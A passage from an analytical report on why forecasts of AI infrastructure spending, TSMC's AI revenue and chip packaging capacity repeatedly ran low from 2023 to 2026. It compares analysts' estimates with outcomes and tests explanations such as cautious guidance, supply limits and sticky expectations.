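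Some computing power never appears in a hyperscaler's capex. CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026) reports that Alphabet agreed to rent AI chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, about $11 billion a year. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company planned to use more outside capacity and that this would reduce margins in the short term, as an operating expense would. Alphabet now also sells complete systems built around its TPU chips. Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet's release gives no reason for the rise, but any TPU systems it builds for sale would fall under the buyer's budget.

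### Analysts' forecasts for the group

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' consensus implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by roughly 20% that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). It grew by more than 50% both times. The size of the surprise follows without knowing the dollar amounts, because both growth rates start from the previous year's spending:

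1.50 ÷ 1.20 = 1.25

Actual spending was thus at least 25% above the forecast in each year. If "roughly 20%" could mean anything from 15% to 25%, that minimum lies between 20% and 30%.

The surprises are larger in Vanguard's series. Growth of 20% from $154 billion would have brought spending to $185 billion in 2024, but actual spending was $241 billion, or 1.30 times as much. Growth of 20% from $241 billion would have brought it to $289 billion in 2025, but actual spending was $416 billion, or 1.44 times as much. However, Vanguard and Goldman Sachs may count different companies, and the figures depend significantly on which companies are included.

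A series for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone gives a lower result. *A $400 billion bonanza* (Nguyen and Bary, 2025) reports that in August 2025, analysts at Roth Capital Partners put the consensus for these four companies at $350 billion for the year. The analysts also gave increases of $115 billion for 2025 and $81 billion for 2024, which imply spending of $235 billion in 2024 and $154 billion in 2023. This makes the surprise for 2024 1.27. Goldman Sachs later put the four companies' 2025 spending at $360 billion, according to investingLive, which makes the surprise for that year 1.28.

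One-year surprises of this size become much larger over two years for anyone who extrapolates the growth rate. A forecaster who started from Vanguard's 2023 total and assumed 20% growth in each of the next two years would have expected $222 billion in 2025. Actual spending was 1.88 times that. Analysts avoided some of this error by starting again from the latest spending each January, but a compute projection written in 2023 and never updated had no such correction.

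The next table compares forecasts of combined capex with the outcome or the latest estimate, in billions of dollars. The forecasts in the first two rows apply Goldman Sachs's 20% figure to Vanguard's totals.

| Date of forecast | Year forecast | Months to end of year | Forecast | Outcome or latest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | 2024 | 12 | 185 | 241 | 1.30 |
| Jan 2025 | 2025 | 12 | 289 | 416 | 1.44 |
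| Aug 2025 (four companies) | 2025 | 4 | 350 | 360 | 1.03 |
| Aug 2025 (four companies) | 2026 | 16 | 402 | Up to 725 | 1.80 |
| Oct 2025 | 2026 | 14 | 465 | 790 | 1.70 |
| Dec 2025 | 2026 | 12 | 527 | 790 | 1.50 |

The August 2025 forecasts make the best comparison, since both were made on the same date for the same four companies. Analysts were off by about 3% for 2025. For 2026 they were off by as much as 80%, if the companies spend the full $725 billion that Goldman Sachs expected in June 2026. The investingLive article gives the $725 billion as 2025 spending in its summary and as 2026 spending in its main text. The main text must be right, because $725 billion is far above any count of 2025 spending.

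### A changed plan and a wrong forecast

Meta can decide in April to build more than it planned in January, and that change doesn't make the January plan a bad prediction. An analyst who underestimates Meta's budget, however, has mispredicted Meta's decision. Meta's capital spending for 2026 involves both a revised plan and analyst underestimates, and the published figures are good enough to separate the two roughly.

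In August 2025, analysts expected Meta's capex to rise by $25 billion in 2026. If they placed 2025 at $69 billion, the midpoint of Meta's range at the time, they expected about $94 billion for 2026. Meta's first plan, in January 2026, had a midpoint of $125 billion, 1.33 times as much. By October, Meta had raised the midpoint to $140 billion, which was 1.12 times its first plan and about 1.49 times the analysts' forecast. Most of the surprise arose because analysts underestimated Meta's first plan, and the rest came from Meta's later revisions.

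Once a company publishes a plan, analysts' forecasts stay close to it. Just before Meta's October 2026 results, the consensus forecast for its 2026 capex was about $140 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), within Meta's range at the time of $130–145 billion. Analysts are also accurate about the latest quarter. CBINEWS reports that they expected Alphabet to spend $44.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Alphabet spent $44.9 billion. It also reports that Alphabet raised its plan for the year by $15 billion.

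The large errors come from years for which companies have not yet given guidance. Analysts expected Alphabet's capex to rise by $9 billion in 2026, but its July plan implies a rise of $104–114 billion.

Of these two errors, only the companies' own can be relevant to the planning fallacy. In 2025 Meta went over budget by 16% and Alphabet by 22%. Taken alone, these overruns are what the planning fallacy predicts. Flyvbjerg's rail projects also went over budget, and nobody took that as evidence that extra railways had been built.

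Data center budgets, like Nvidia's revenue, can rise because companies buy more or because components cost more. Meta's April 2025 increase was partly for additional data centers, so some of the extra money bought more capacity. But a capex surprise of 1.16 does not measure the extra computing power. A forecaster who adds 16% to a compute projection because of it is assuming that prices stayed the same.

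### The forecasts for 2026

The consensus estimate of hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending rose from $465 billion to $527 billion during the autumn of 2025, according to Goldman Sachs. Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha told Fortune's Gerut that it had reached $790 billion by October 2026. That is 1.50 times the December estimate of $527 billion, compared with at least 1.25 times in each of the previous two years.

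This comparison holds only if Goldman Sachs and Visible Alpha count similar sets of companies, and they probably do. Visible Alpha puts 2025 capex at $404 billion. Goldman Sachs gives a figure only for the third quarter of that year, $106 billion. Meta and Alphabet together spent about 3.8 times their third-quarter amount over the whole of 2025. If the same ratio applies to Goldman Sachs's group, it spent about $400 billion that year.

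In December 2025, the consensus among analysts was that year-over-year capex growth would slow sharply, from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 49% in the fourth quarter and 25% by the end of 2026. Meta's capex did grow by 49% in the fourth quarter, but Alphabet's grew by 95%. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's grew by 80% and Alphabet's by 114%.

Goldman Sachs warned that consensus was probably too low again. It noted that spending on new technology peaked at 1.5% of GDP or more in earlier investment booms, compared with 0.8% for AI in 2025. From this it concluded that 2026 capex could exceed consensus by as much as $200 billion and reach $727 billion. The latest estimate is 9% above that total.

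The year isn't over, so the $790 billion figure is partly a forecast. Hyperscalers spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, and analysts expected another $469 billion in the second, according to Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026), which counts Oracle along with the usual four companies. To reach the resulting total of $799 billion, spending in the second half would have to exceed spending in the first by 42%. Vanguard's figure of $777 billion for 2026 must also include an estimate, although its chart labels it as actual spending.

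Alphabet may spend less than the $195–205 billion it planned in July. It spent $132 billion in the first nine months, so it would need to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that range, which is 23% to 42% more than it spent in the third. Its capex rose by 14% from the second quarter to the third, and another 14% rise would bring the year's total to about $191 billion, just short of the range. That total would still be far higher than anything analysts forecast in 2025.

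### Estimates for 2027 and beyond

The largest revisions are to forecasts for 2027. A Barron's analysis, published by Dow Jones, compared more than a decade of analysts' capex forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The consensus forecast for Alphabet's 2027 capex had risen from an initial $82 billion to $301 billion. Alphabet's capex passed the initial figure in 2025.

Barron's found increases in all five companies' estimates for fiscal 2027:

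| Company | Rise in the fiscal 2027 capex estimate |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

The average revision is 183%, compared with 33% over the past decade, so even the ordinary revision was large and upward. A forecaster could use that 33% as a base rate for early capex estimates, but only loosely, because the five companies are on the list for having grown into giants and the decade includes part of the present boom. Microsoft's figure may be smaller partly because its fiscal 2027 ends in June 2027, which leaves out six months of growth that Alphabet's includes.

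These are changes in forecasts, and there are no outcomes yet to compare them with. The new estimate for Alphabet, about 1.5 times the company's plan for 2026, could turn out too high. Ashkenazi still expected a significant increase in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *Alphabet上调全年资本开支预期* (2026), but Alphabet had given no range for that year.

Analysts now expect much faster growth in the year ahead than they did at the start of 2024 and 2025, when they forecast 20%. Gerut reports a 2027 consensus of $1.2 trillion for the group, which implies growth of about 52%. If capex growth in 2027 only matches the "more than 50%" of 2024 and 2025, spending will be close to the consensus. The record from those years does not support multiplying the new consensus by the old ratio of 1.25, which would give $1.5 trillion, because that ratio measured how far a cautious forecast fell short.

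Forecasts for later years are still flat. Vanguard's series stays between about $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that the four largest companies would spend $5.3 trillion by the end of 2030. Subtracting $725 billion for 2026 leaves a similar average of $1.14 trillion a year for the other four years. Analysts forecast the same kind of plateau for Nvidia in January 2024 and were wrong within months.

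A plateau is more plausible at this level of spending than it was earlier. Goldman Sachs argued in December 2025 that supply bottlenecks or investor appetite would limit hyperscalers' spending before a lack of cash did. Less than a year later, Alphabet's quarterly capex was 121% of the cash its operations generated, and the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Meta's free cash flow was also negative, by $2.1 billion. Both companies can borrow much more, but further increases in spending now depend on lenders and shareholders as well as the companies' own plans.

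## How TSMC, chip packaging and memory makers raised output

The hyperscalers' larger budgets could add computing power only as fast as TSMC and the memory makers could raise output. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals, so its forecasts are the closest thing to a public forecast of AI chip production. However, they are forecasts of revenue, and TSMC has changed its definition of AI revenue since the first forecast.

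### TSMC's forecasts of AI revenue

The first forecast dates from July 2023, two months after Nvidia's $11 billion guidance. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive C.C. Wei put server AI processors at about 6% of revenue. He expected this business to grow close to 50% a year for five years and reach a low-teens percentage of revenue. The category included central processors (CPUs) as well as graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators, provided they trained or ran AI models.

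The two parts of that forecast are hard to reconcile. At 50% growth a year, AI revenue would be 7.6 times as large after five years. If TSMC's total revenue grew by 15–20% a year, its target at the time, AI would make up 18–23% of the total by then. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the forecast came from a model that assumed a certain share of data center processors would be AI processors. He said TSMC had yet to fit the model to real data, and that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI.

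In January 2025 TSMC issued a new forecast and changed its definition of AI accelerators. In Wei's remarks, as reproduced by SemiWiki, the term "now" covered GPUs, custom AI chips and controllers for high-bandwidth memory, all for data centers. The earlier definition had included CPUs but not memory controllers. Under the new one, AI accelerator revenue had more than tripled in a year to reach close to a mid-teens percentage of TSMC's 2024 revenue. According to the fuller quotation in On Energy's *TSMC's AI Accelerator Revenue Set to Skyrocket*, Wei expected it to double in 2025 and to grow at a rate approaching the mid-40s percent a year over the five years from 2024.

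The change of definition makes little difference to the totals. BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call* records that TSMC's revenue grew 30% to $90 billion in 2024, so 2023 revenue was about $69 billion. The old definition gives 6% of 2023 revenue, or $4.2 billion. The new one gives 15% of 2024 revenue, or $13.5 billion, and because that followed "more than tripling", the 2023 figure under the new definition was below $4.5 billion.

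A year later, in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei raised the forecast growth rate for 2024 to 2029 to the mid-to-high 50s percent. The table converts the three forecasts to dollars, using 57% for the last. The amounts are approximate because TSMC publishes only rounded shares.

| Date of forecast | AI revenue in base year | Growth a year | Multiple after five years | Implied AI revenue |
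|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | $4.2bn (2023) | 50% | 7.6 | $32bn in 2028 |
| Jan 2025 | $13.5bn (2024) | 45% | 6.4 | $87bn in 2029 |
| Jan 2026 | $13.5bn (2024) | 57% | 9.5 | $129bn in 2029 |

The 2023 forecast was far too low. Annual growth of 50% would have brought AI revenue to $6.2 billion in 2024 and $9.3 billion in 2025. The actual figures were about $13.5 billion and $22 billion, or 2.2 and 2.4 times the forecast. AI revenue in 2025 exceeded the level the forecast implied for 2027.

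TSMC's forecast for 2025 alone, that revenue from AI accelerators would double, seems to have been too high. Doubling from 14% or 15% of 2024's $90 billion would have meant $25–27 billion, or 21–22% of TSMC's 2025 revenue of $122 billion. TSMC reported a share in the high teens, or roughly $21–23 billion, so growth was between 54% and 84%. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 68% over nearly the same twelve months, which is within that range.

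Weak demand is an unlikely explanation. According to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's October 2025 call, the company described AI demand as stronger than three months earlier, and in January 2026 Wei called capacity "very tight". The US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip explains some of the gap, and limited output probably explains much of the rest. So TSMC overestimated its AI sales one year ahead despite having a good view of its own order book, though it had greatly underestimated them over a longer horizon.

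The January 2026 increase is also larger than a change from 45% to 57% suggests. The Taipei Times (2025) wrote that growth would "quicken" to 45% a year after doubling in 2025, but the 45% average included 2025. Doubling in the first year leaves a multiple of 3.2 for the other four, or 34% a year, so TSMC was expecting a sharp slowdown. The new forecast came after growth of about 63% in 2025 and leaves a multiple of 5.9 for the same four years, or 56% a year, which is only slightly slower than in 2025.

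Wei has since declined to update the number. In July 2026, he said only that growth was stronger than TSMC had forecast in January (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In October, he said the January estimate might be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

### Guidance for total revenue

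Each January, TSMC also forecasts its total revenue growth for the year, and it revises the forecast in later quarters. The ratio in the next table is actual or latest expected revenue divided by the revenue that the January forecast implied.

| Year | First guidance | Later guidance | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 23% | – | 30% | 1.06 |
| 2025 | Close to mid-20s | Close to mid-30s (Oct) | 35.9% | 1.09 |
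| 2026 | Close to 30% | Above 30% (Apr), slightly above 40% (Jul), about 44% (Oct) | Year not over | 1.11 so far |

The 2024 guidance comes from Stock Market Nerd's *Taiwan Semi Q4 2024 Earnings Review*. S&P Global (2026) gives the 2026 guidance before and after July. October's increase was the third of the year, according to 黃 (2026), *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*.

These surprises are much smaller than those for AI revenue, because most of TSMC's sales come from other chips. In July 2023 the company cut its revenue forecast for that year from a low-to-mid single-digit percentage decline to one of about 10%. Wei said AI demand was very good but too small to offset weak sales of nearly everything else.

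AI accelerators accounted for a little over 40% of TSMC's revenue growth in 2024 (about $9 billion of $21 billion) and roughly a quarter in 2025 (about $8.5 billion of $32 billion). The 2025 figure understates AI's contribution. TSMC's high-performance computing segment, which includes AI accelerators, accounted for more than three quarters of that year's growth. Some of the segment's growth came from chips for network switches, and Wei told analysts that AI was driving those sales too.

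TSMC has not always separated volume from price. When asked in July 2023 how much of the 50% growth forecast was volume, Wei said the company could not split it, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. The evidence is better for the second quarter of 2026, when wafer shipments were 4.8% above consensus and average prices were below it, according to S&P Global. That upside surprise was in physical output, which is rare in AI hardware.

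### Why packaging ran short before wafers

A finished AI chip needs processor wafers, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits how many can be made. If suppliers have enough wafers for 100 chips, memory for 80 and packaging capacity for 50, they can deliver 50. Doubling packaging capacity would then raise output by only 60%, to 80 chips, because memory would become the limit.

In 2023 TSMC had spare wafer capacity. Its advanced processes, which it defines as 7-nanometer and below, brought in 53% of wafer revenue in the second quarter. (The numbers name generations of manufacturing process, and smaller ones are newer.) AI processors made up 6% of total revenue, or only about a tenth of revenue from advanced processes. Phone and computer companies were ordering less and using up their stocks of chips, and TSMC's factories were less busy than in the previous quarter. Wei said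 the company had no problem supplying wafers for AI. It could move capacity from one customer to another without building anything.

TSMC's C.C. Wei said on an earnings call that it was very hard to meet all of the customers' orders for CoWoS packaging, and that the company would add "roughly probably 2x" to its capacity. TSMC later corrected the transcript to say that capacity would double from 2023 to 2024. The correction matters because adding twice the existing capacity would triple it.

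TSMC probably expanded its packaging capacity more than planned in 2024. Its AI accelerator revenue more than tripled that year, and nearly all accelerators with high-bandwidth memory need this type of packaging. Doubling capacity could have supported that growth only if revenue per package rose or TSMC had used its 2023 capacity inefficiently. TSMC does not publish how many wafers it can package, so revenue is the best public measure.

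Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, finance chief Wendell Huang said on the January 2026 earnings call. In dollars, that is a rise of about 70%, from about $7 billion to a little over $12 billion. Huang expected the share to reach the low teens in 2026. With revenue growth of 44%, that would be roughly $19–23 billion.

Packaging revenue is an imperfect guide to the number of chips, because the packages are getting bigger. According to 张, in *台积电法说会*, TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. It is developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. A larger package holds more processors and memory, but fewer fit on a wafer. To estimate computing power from the number of packaging wafers, forecasters therefore need to know which chips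 TSMC is packaging.

Packaging grew quickly partly because it is cheap compared with making wafers. In earlier years, packaging took less than about 10% of TSMC's capital spending, a share that would be under $3 billion at 2024 spending levels. For 2025, TSMC planned to spend 10–20% of a $38–42 billion budget on packaging and about 70% on advanced processes, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*.

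TSMC's total capital spending didn't rise in the first phase of the boom. It spent about $30 billion in 2023, less than the $32–36 billion it had budgeted, and about the same in 2024, so it met AI demand in those years mainly with existing wafer factories and a relatively small investment in packaging. Spending rose to $40.9 billion in 2025, and the 2026 budget is $60–64 billion.

### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also shifted production toward AI. In January 2026, Longport reported that memory makers were prioritizing high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which was forcing consumer electronics makers to raise prices. The investment bank Macquarie forecast an 11.6% fall in smartphone sales that year.

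Memory prices suggest that total output grew much less than demand. In July 2026 Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was 67.7%. At an 86% margin, memory that costs $14 to make sells for $100. Wei added that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it.

Memory makers' revenue is therefore a worse measure of AI chip supply than TSMC's, because higher prices alone can raise it so much.

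### How long each kind of expansion takes

TSMC's record gives some typical times between a decision and extra output:

| Way of adding supply | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reassign idle wafer capacity | AI processors in 2023 | Normal production time |
| Expand packaging | Plan of July 2023 to double CoWoS capacity in 2024 | Up to about 18 months |
| Add a factory in Taiwan | 3-nanometer plant in Tainan, announced October 2026 and due in the first half of 2028 | 15 to 20 months, if on time |
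| Build a factory abroad | First Arizona plant, April 2021 to the fourth quarter of 2024 | About 3.5 years |
| Develop a new process and bring it to high volume | A14, due in 2028 | 5 to 7 years |

The time for Tainan is counted from the public announcement, but TSMC may have started preparing earlier. TSMC also converts 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips, which avoids waiting for a new building but reduces 5-nanometer output. The 5-nanometer process fell from 36% of wafer revenue in 2025 to 28% in the third quarter of 2026, while 3-nanometer rose from 24% to 33%.

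The Arizona plant is an example of the planning fallacy followed by an overcorrection. In July 2023 Liu called the original schedule aggressive and said that too few workers had the skills to install the equipment. He moved the start of production to 2025, but high-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024. TSMC now expects its second Arizona plant to start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned.

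TSMC has been more reliable with new processes. In July 2023 it scheduled volume production of 2-nanometer chips for 2025, and production began on time in the fourth quarter. A discount based on data center delays would have been too large for this schedule. But starting production is only the first step, and 2-nanometer chips still brought in just 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

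### Who takes the risk of expanding

New capacity can sit idle if demand falls, and TSMC and its customers share that risk. Customers reduce their suppliers' share by committing to buy in advance. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments, for example, are 2.2 times the revenue TSMC expects in 2026, although they presumably also cover memory and other parts.

TSMC has had little need for customer prepayments to finance its expansion. In 2025 its operations generated NT$2.3 trillion in cash, and it spent NT$1.3 trillion on capital projects. Its greater difficulty is judging how much of the demand is real. Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about investing $52–56 billion, and that he had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. Customers now have to start working with TSMC at least two to three years before they need the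 chips.

Wei assumes that customers' combined forecasts are too high. He said in July 2026 that each customer gives him an honest number, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, several chip designers may each plan on winning the same cloud company's order, so their forecasts add up to more chips than that company will buy. TSMC makes its own estimate of demand and builds capacity to meet it.

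TSMC also checks whether its customers' data centers will be ready, to avoid making chips that will end up in storage. It looks at the buildings, locations and racks, and by October it was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power at American sites. Wei says the findings so far have been good. TSMC's production plans therefore already allow for some customer optimism, and a forecaster who starts from those plans should apply a smaller discount than one who starts from AI companies' announcements. How much smaller is hard to say, because TSMC does not publish its estimate or the customers' totals.

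### Limits on supply in 2026

In 2023 Wei expected the packaging shortage to ease toward the end of 2024. Capacity then grew several times over, but demand grew faster, and in July 2026 he said that packaging was still tight enough to limit his customers' growth. He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology, because it could ease the shortage somewhat and let TSMC sell more wafers.

Wafers are now scarce as well. TSMC's factories ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global, leaving almost no idle capacity to reassign. AI accelerators had already grown from about a tenth of the advanced business in mid-2023 to about a quarter in 2025. In January 2026, cloud companies told TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck and that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier. They had a reason to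 play down other problems, since they were asking him for more chips.

Most of the additional wafer capacity will come in 2027 and 2028. TSMC expects its yearly 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. New 3-nanometer plants should start in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona that summer, followed by one in Japan and another in Tainan in 2028. A sudden increase in orders today would add little output before then, except through converting existing capacity and small productivity gains.

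A tight supply of chipmaking equipment could delay these plans. In July 2026 Huang foresaw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion. By October he described equipment supply as tight, though he said TSMC had worked with its suppliers well in advance. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company left its capital spending budget unchanged in October despite raising its revenue forecast. Analysts expect the budget to grow again in 2027, to $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. Much of that money would pay for chips that come out in 2028 or later.

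## Why the forecasts ran low, and whether that will last

Forecasts of Nvidia's revenue, the hyperscalers' capex and TSMC's AI sales were mostly too low in the same years. There are four plausible causes: demand jumped after the forecasts were made, companies issued guidance they expected to beat, suppliers forecast only what they could build, and analysts assumed that fast growth would fade. Each cause should leave a different pattern of errors, and some are more likely to continue than others.

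### A jump in demand

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the resulting demand took months to show up in chip orders. If this jump in demand were the only reason forecasts ran low, forecasts made before the orders would be far too low, and later ones would be about right.

The early errors fit this explanation. The January 2023 forecast for Nvidia's July 2024 quarter was too low by a factor of 3.4, and in May 2023 Nvidia had seen orders that analysts hadn't.

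The later errors don't fit that explanation. To compare forecasts over different horizons, each ratio can be converted to a yearly rate by raising it to the power of 12 divided by the number of months ahead. On that basis, the January 2023 forecast was too low by a factor of 2.3 a year, and the January 2024 forecasts by 1.6 to 1.7. The error fell to 1.2 to 1.3 for the May 2024 forecasts for fiscal 2026, but rose to 1.3 to 1.5 for the June 2025 forecasts. TSMC made its first AI forecast eight months after ChatGPT came out, when its chairman was already talking about a frenzy, yet its AI revenue in 2025 was still 2.4 times what that forecast implied.

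Demand may have kept jumping in ways nobody could have foreseen. If each year's news were equally likely to be good or bad, three good years in a row would happen one time in eight, which is too often to rule out chance.

### Guidance set to be beaten

Managers have a reason to keep expectations a little below what they think they will deliver. Earlier research found that share prices fall more after a shortfall than they rise after a beat of the same size.

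Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, looked for signs of this in forecasts of earnings per share. They tracked how the median analyst forecast for each company changed as its results approached, using forecasts from 1984 to 2001 that covered 53,653 company-quarters. Analysts typically started too high and then lowered their forecasts. In the 1980s the median forecast was still too high when results came out, but from 1992 it ended too low, by a median of one cent a share.

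Many companies let executives trade only in a short window after results, so an executive who plans to sell wants good news at that time. The study found that when insiders were net sellers in the 20 trading days after results, the company had met or beaten the last forecast 66% of the time, compared with 54% otherwise.

Insiders might simply sell after good news, so the researchers also looked at quarters in which analysts' initial forecasts were too high. Analysts then cut their forecasts to a level the company could meet or beat in 27% of cases where insiders later sold, and in 21% of the others. The gap in beat rates also remained after controlling for company size, growth and profitability. But Richardson and colleagues couldn't observe what managers told analysts, so the evidence that managers steer forecasts is indirect.

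Nvidia's steady run of small beats looks like the last stage of this process. In the earlier stage, though, the analysts in the study started too high and cut their forecasts, whereas analysts of AI hardware started too low and kept raising theirs. Cautious guidance also can't explain the surprise in May 2023, which came from the guidance itself.

Companies may also have a reason to understate capex. Goldman Sachs noted in December 2025 that investors had moved out of AI infrastructure companies that were borrowing to pay for capex while their operating earnings came under pressure. But the possible effect is limited. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned at least $640 billion of capex for 2026 in January, including an estimate for Microsoft, and $720–740 billion by October. The midpoint of the October range is 14% above the January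 figure, while analysts' December 2025 forecast for the hyperscalers now looks about 50% too low. Even if the whole increase came from deliberately low January plans, it would account for only about a third of the analysts' error in proportional terms.

### Forecasts from a sold-out supplier

A supplier with more orders than chips sells whatever it can make, so its revenue forecast is in effect a forecast of its own output. If it beats that forecast, either output or prices were higher than expected.

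Beats of this kind should be fairly small in a single quarter. Chips take months to make, so most of those sold in a quarter are already in production when Nvidia issues its guidance. Faster packaging, testing and delivery can add only a limited amount to sales. Nvidia's sales in the July 2023 quarter were 23% above guidance that was only about two months old. Nvidia probably left some of the supply it expected out of that guidance, so caution and supply limits both contributed to the gap.

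Supply limits should also produce misses when deliveries run late, even if demand isn't weak, and they have. Nvidia (2022) reported that its data center revenue in mid-2022 was up 61% on the year but somewhat below its expectations because of supply disruptions. In October 2026 Microsoft cut $5 billion from its planned spending for the year, which Fitzgerald attributes to third parties delivering capacity late.

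Over a year or more, the forecast error depends on how fast suppliers expand. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity in 2024, and its AI revenue more than tripled that year.

During a shortage, then, a forecaster learns little about demand from a beat, since everyone already knows demand exceeds supply. A beat is better evidence that more chips exist, provided prices haven't risen. Once supply catches up, revenue follows demand, which suppliers know less about than their own production. Customers who ordered extra chips to keep their place in the queue may also cancel. A supplier's record of beats is therefore an especially unreliable guide at the end of a shortage.

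### Analysts who expect growth to fade

Analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow by 20% in years when it grew by more than 50%, and their forecasts two years ahead were worse. *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an undated note by Michael Barton of the investment firm Coatue, reports a consensus for 2026 of about $518 billion, 65% more than at the start of the year. The consensus passed $518 billion in the autumn of 2025, so analysts must have expected about $314 billion for 2026 in January 2025. The hyperscalers spent more than that in 2025, and the latest estimate for 2026, $790 billion, is 2.5 times the January forecast, though the two counts may cover slightly different companies.

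Expecting growth to fade is usually sensible. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, by Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, found that long-term earnings growth across a broad range of US stocks persisted no more than chance would produce. A company's fast past growth is therefore a weak reason to expect fast growth later. An analyst who starts from this base rate is wrong only to keep it after strong evidence that a particular company is different.

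Analysts do tend to hold on too long. Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2018), in *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, model each new forecast as a mixture:

new forecast = (1 − λ) × best possible forecast + λ × old forecast

An analyst with a λ of zero uses all the news, and a higher λ means slower revision. Nobody can observe the best possible forecast, but researchers can check whether the remaining error on average equals λ/(1 − λ) times the last revision, as the model implies. Using about 54,000 yearly observations of companies' earnings per share from 1989 to 2015, the researchers found that for every dollar by which analysts had raised a forecast, earnings came in another 16.5 cents above the new forecast, which gives a λ of 0.14. A second method, which needed forecasts three years ahead and had only a third of the data, gave 0.06.

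Suppose news justifies raising a revenue forecast from $100 billion to $200 billion. An analyst with a λ of 0.14 would raise it to $186 billion, and actual revenue would on average be 7.5% higher than that. This gap is much smaller than the 25% or more by which analysts underestimated capex.

Nvidia gives an even clearer test. In late May 2024 the consensus forecast for its fiscal 2026 data center revenue was $144 billion, about $50 billion below actual revenue. The 16.5-cent rule would predict an error of only $24 billion even if analysts had forecast zero a year earlier, which would make the upward revision as large as possible. So ordinary slowness in revising forecasts explains at most half of the miss. Analysts may have been unusually slow with Nvidia, since Bouchaud and colleagues find slower revision for companies with volatile earnings. The study's estimates also come from earnings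 rather than revenue, so the comparison is approximate.

Over longer horizons, analysts often make the opposite mistake and forecast too high. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) sorted companies every December from 1981 to 2015 by the earnings growth that analysts expected over the next three to five years. For the top tenth, analysts expected 38% a year. These companies' earnings per share had risen by 56% in the previous three years, but growth then slowed, and analysts cut their forecasts, mostly within a year. The paper estimates that analysts reacted about twice as strongly to news as they should have. The top tenth did contain unusually many companies that went on to grow very fast, but fewer than analysts believed.

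Companies in that group had typically been public for under seven years and had an average market value of $1.6 billion, so they were very different from Nvidia or Microsoft. Still, Nvidia's success was rare, and the study is a reason not to assume that forecasts for fast-growing companies generally run low.

### How well each cause fits

| Cause | Errors it should produce | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
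|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in demand | One very large miss, then accurate forecasts | May 2023; forecasts made before the boom | Large misses in 2024 and 2025, unless demand kept jumping |
| Cautious guidance | Small beats nearly every quarter | Nvidia's beats against its own guidance | May 2023; analysts' errors a year or more ahead |
| Limited supply | Small beats when output improves, misses when deliveries slip | Some quarterly beats; Microsoft's cut in October 2026 | Analysts' low forecasts of budgets that companies had not yet announced |
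| Belief that growth will fade | Low forecasts a year or more ahead, followed by repeated increases | The direction of errors in capex and Nvidia's yearly revenue | The full size of those errors, if analysts were only as slow as usual |

The large yearly errors probably came from both slow revision and further good news. For example, within weeks of analysts forecasting 20% growth for the group, Meta published a 2025 plan whose midpoint was 59% above its 2024 spending. Analysts who then raised their numbers had a much better forecast for 2025, but no comparable improvement for 2026.

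Some of these causes may last longer than others. Cautious guidance can continue indefinitely because it suits the companies. Beats that come from better supply will last as long as the shortage does. Analysts' belief that growth will fade should weaken as they learn from their mistakes. Further jumps in demand are unpredictable by definition.

### Dozens of beats, few observations

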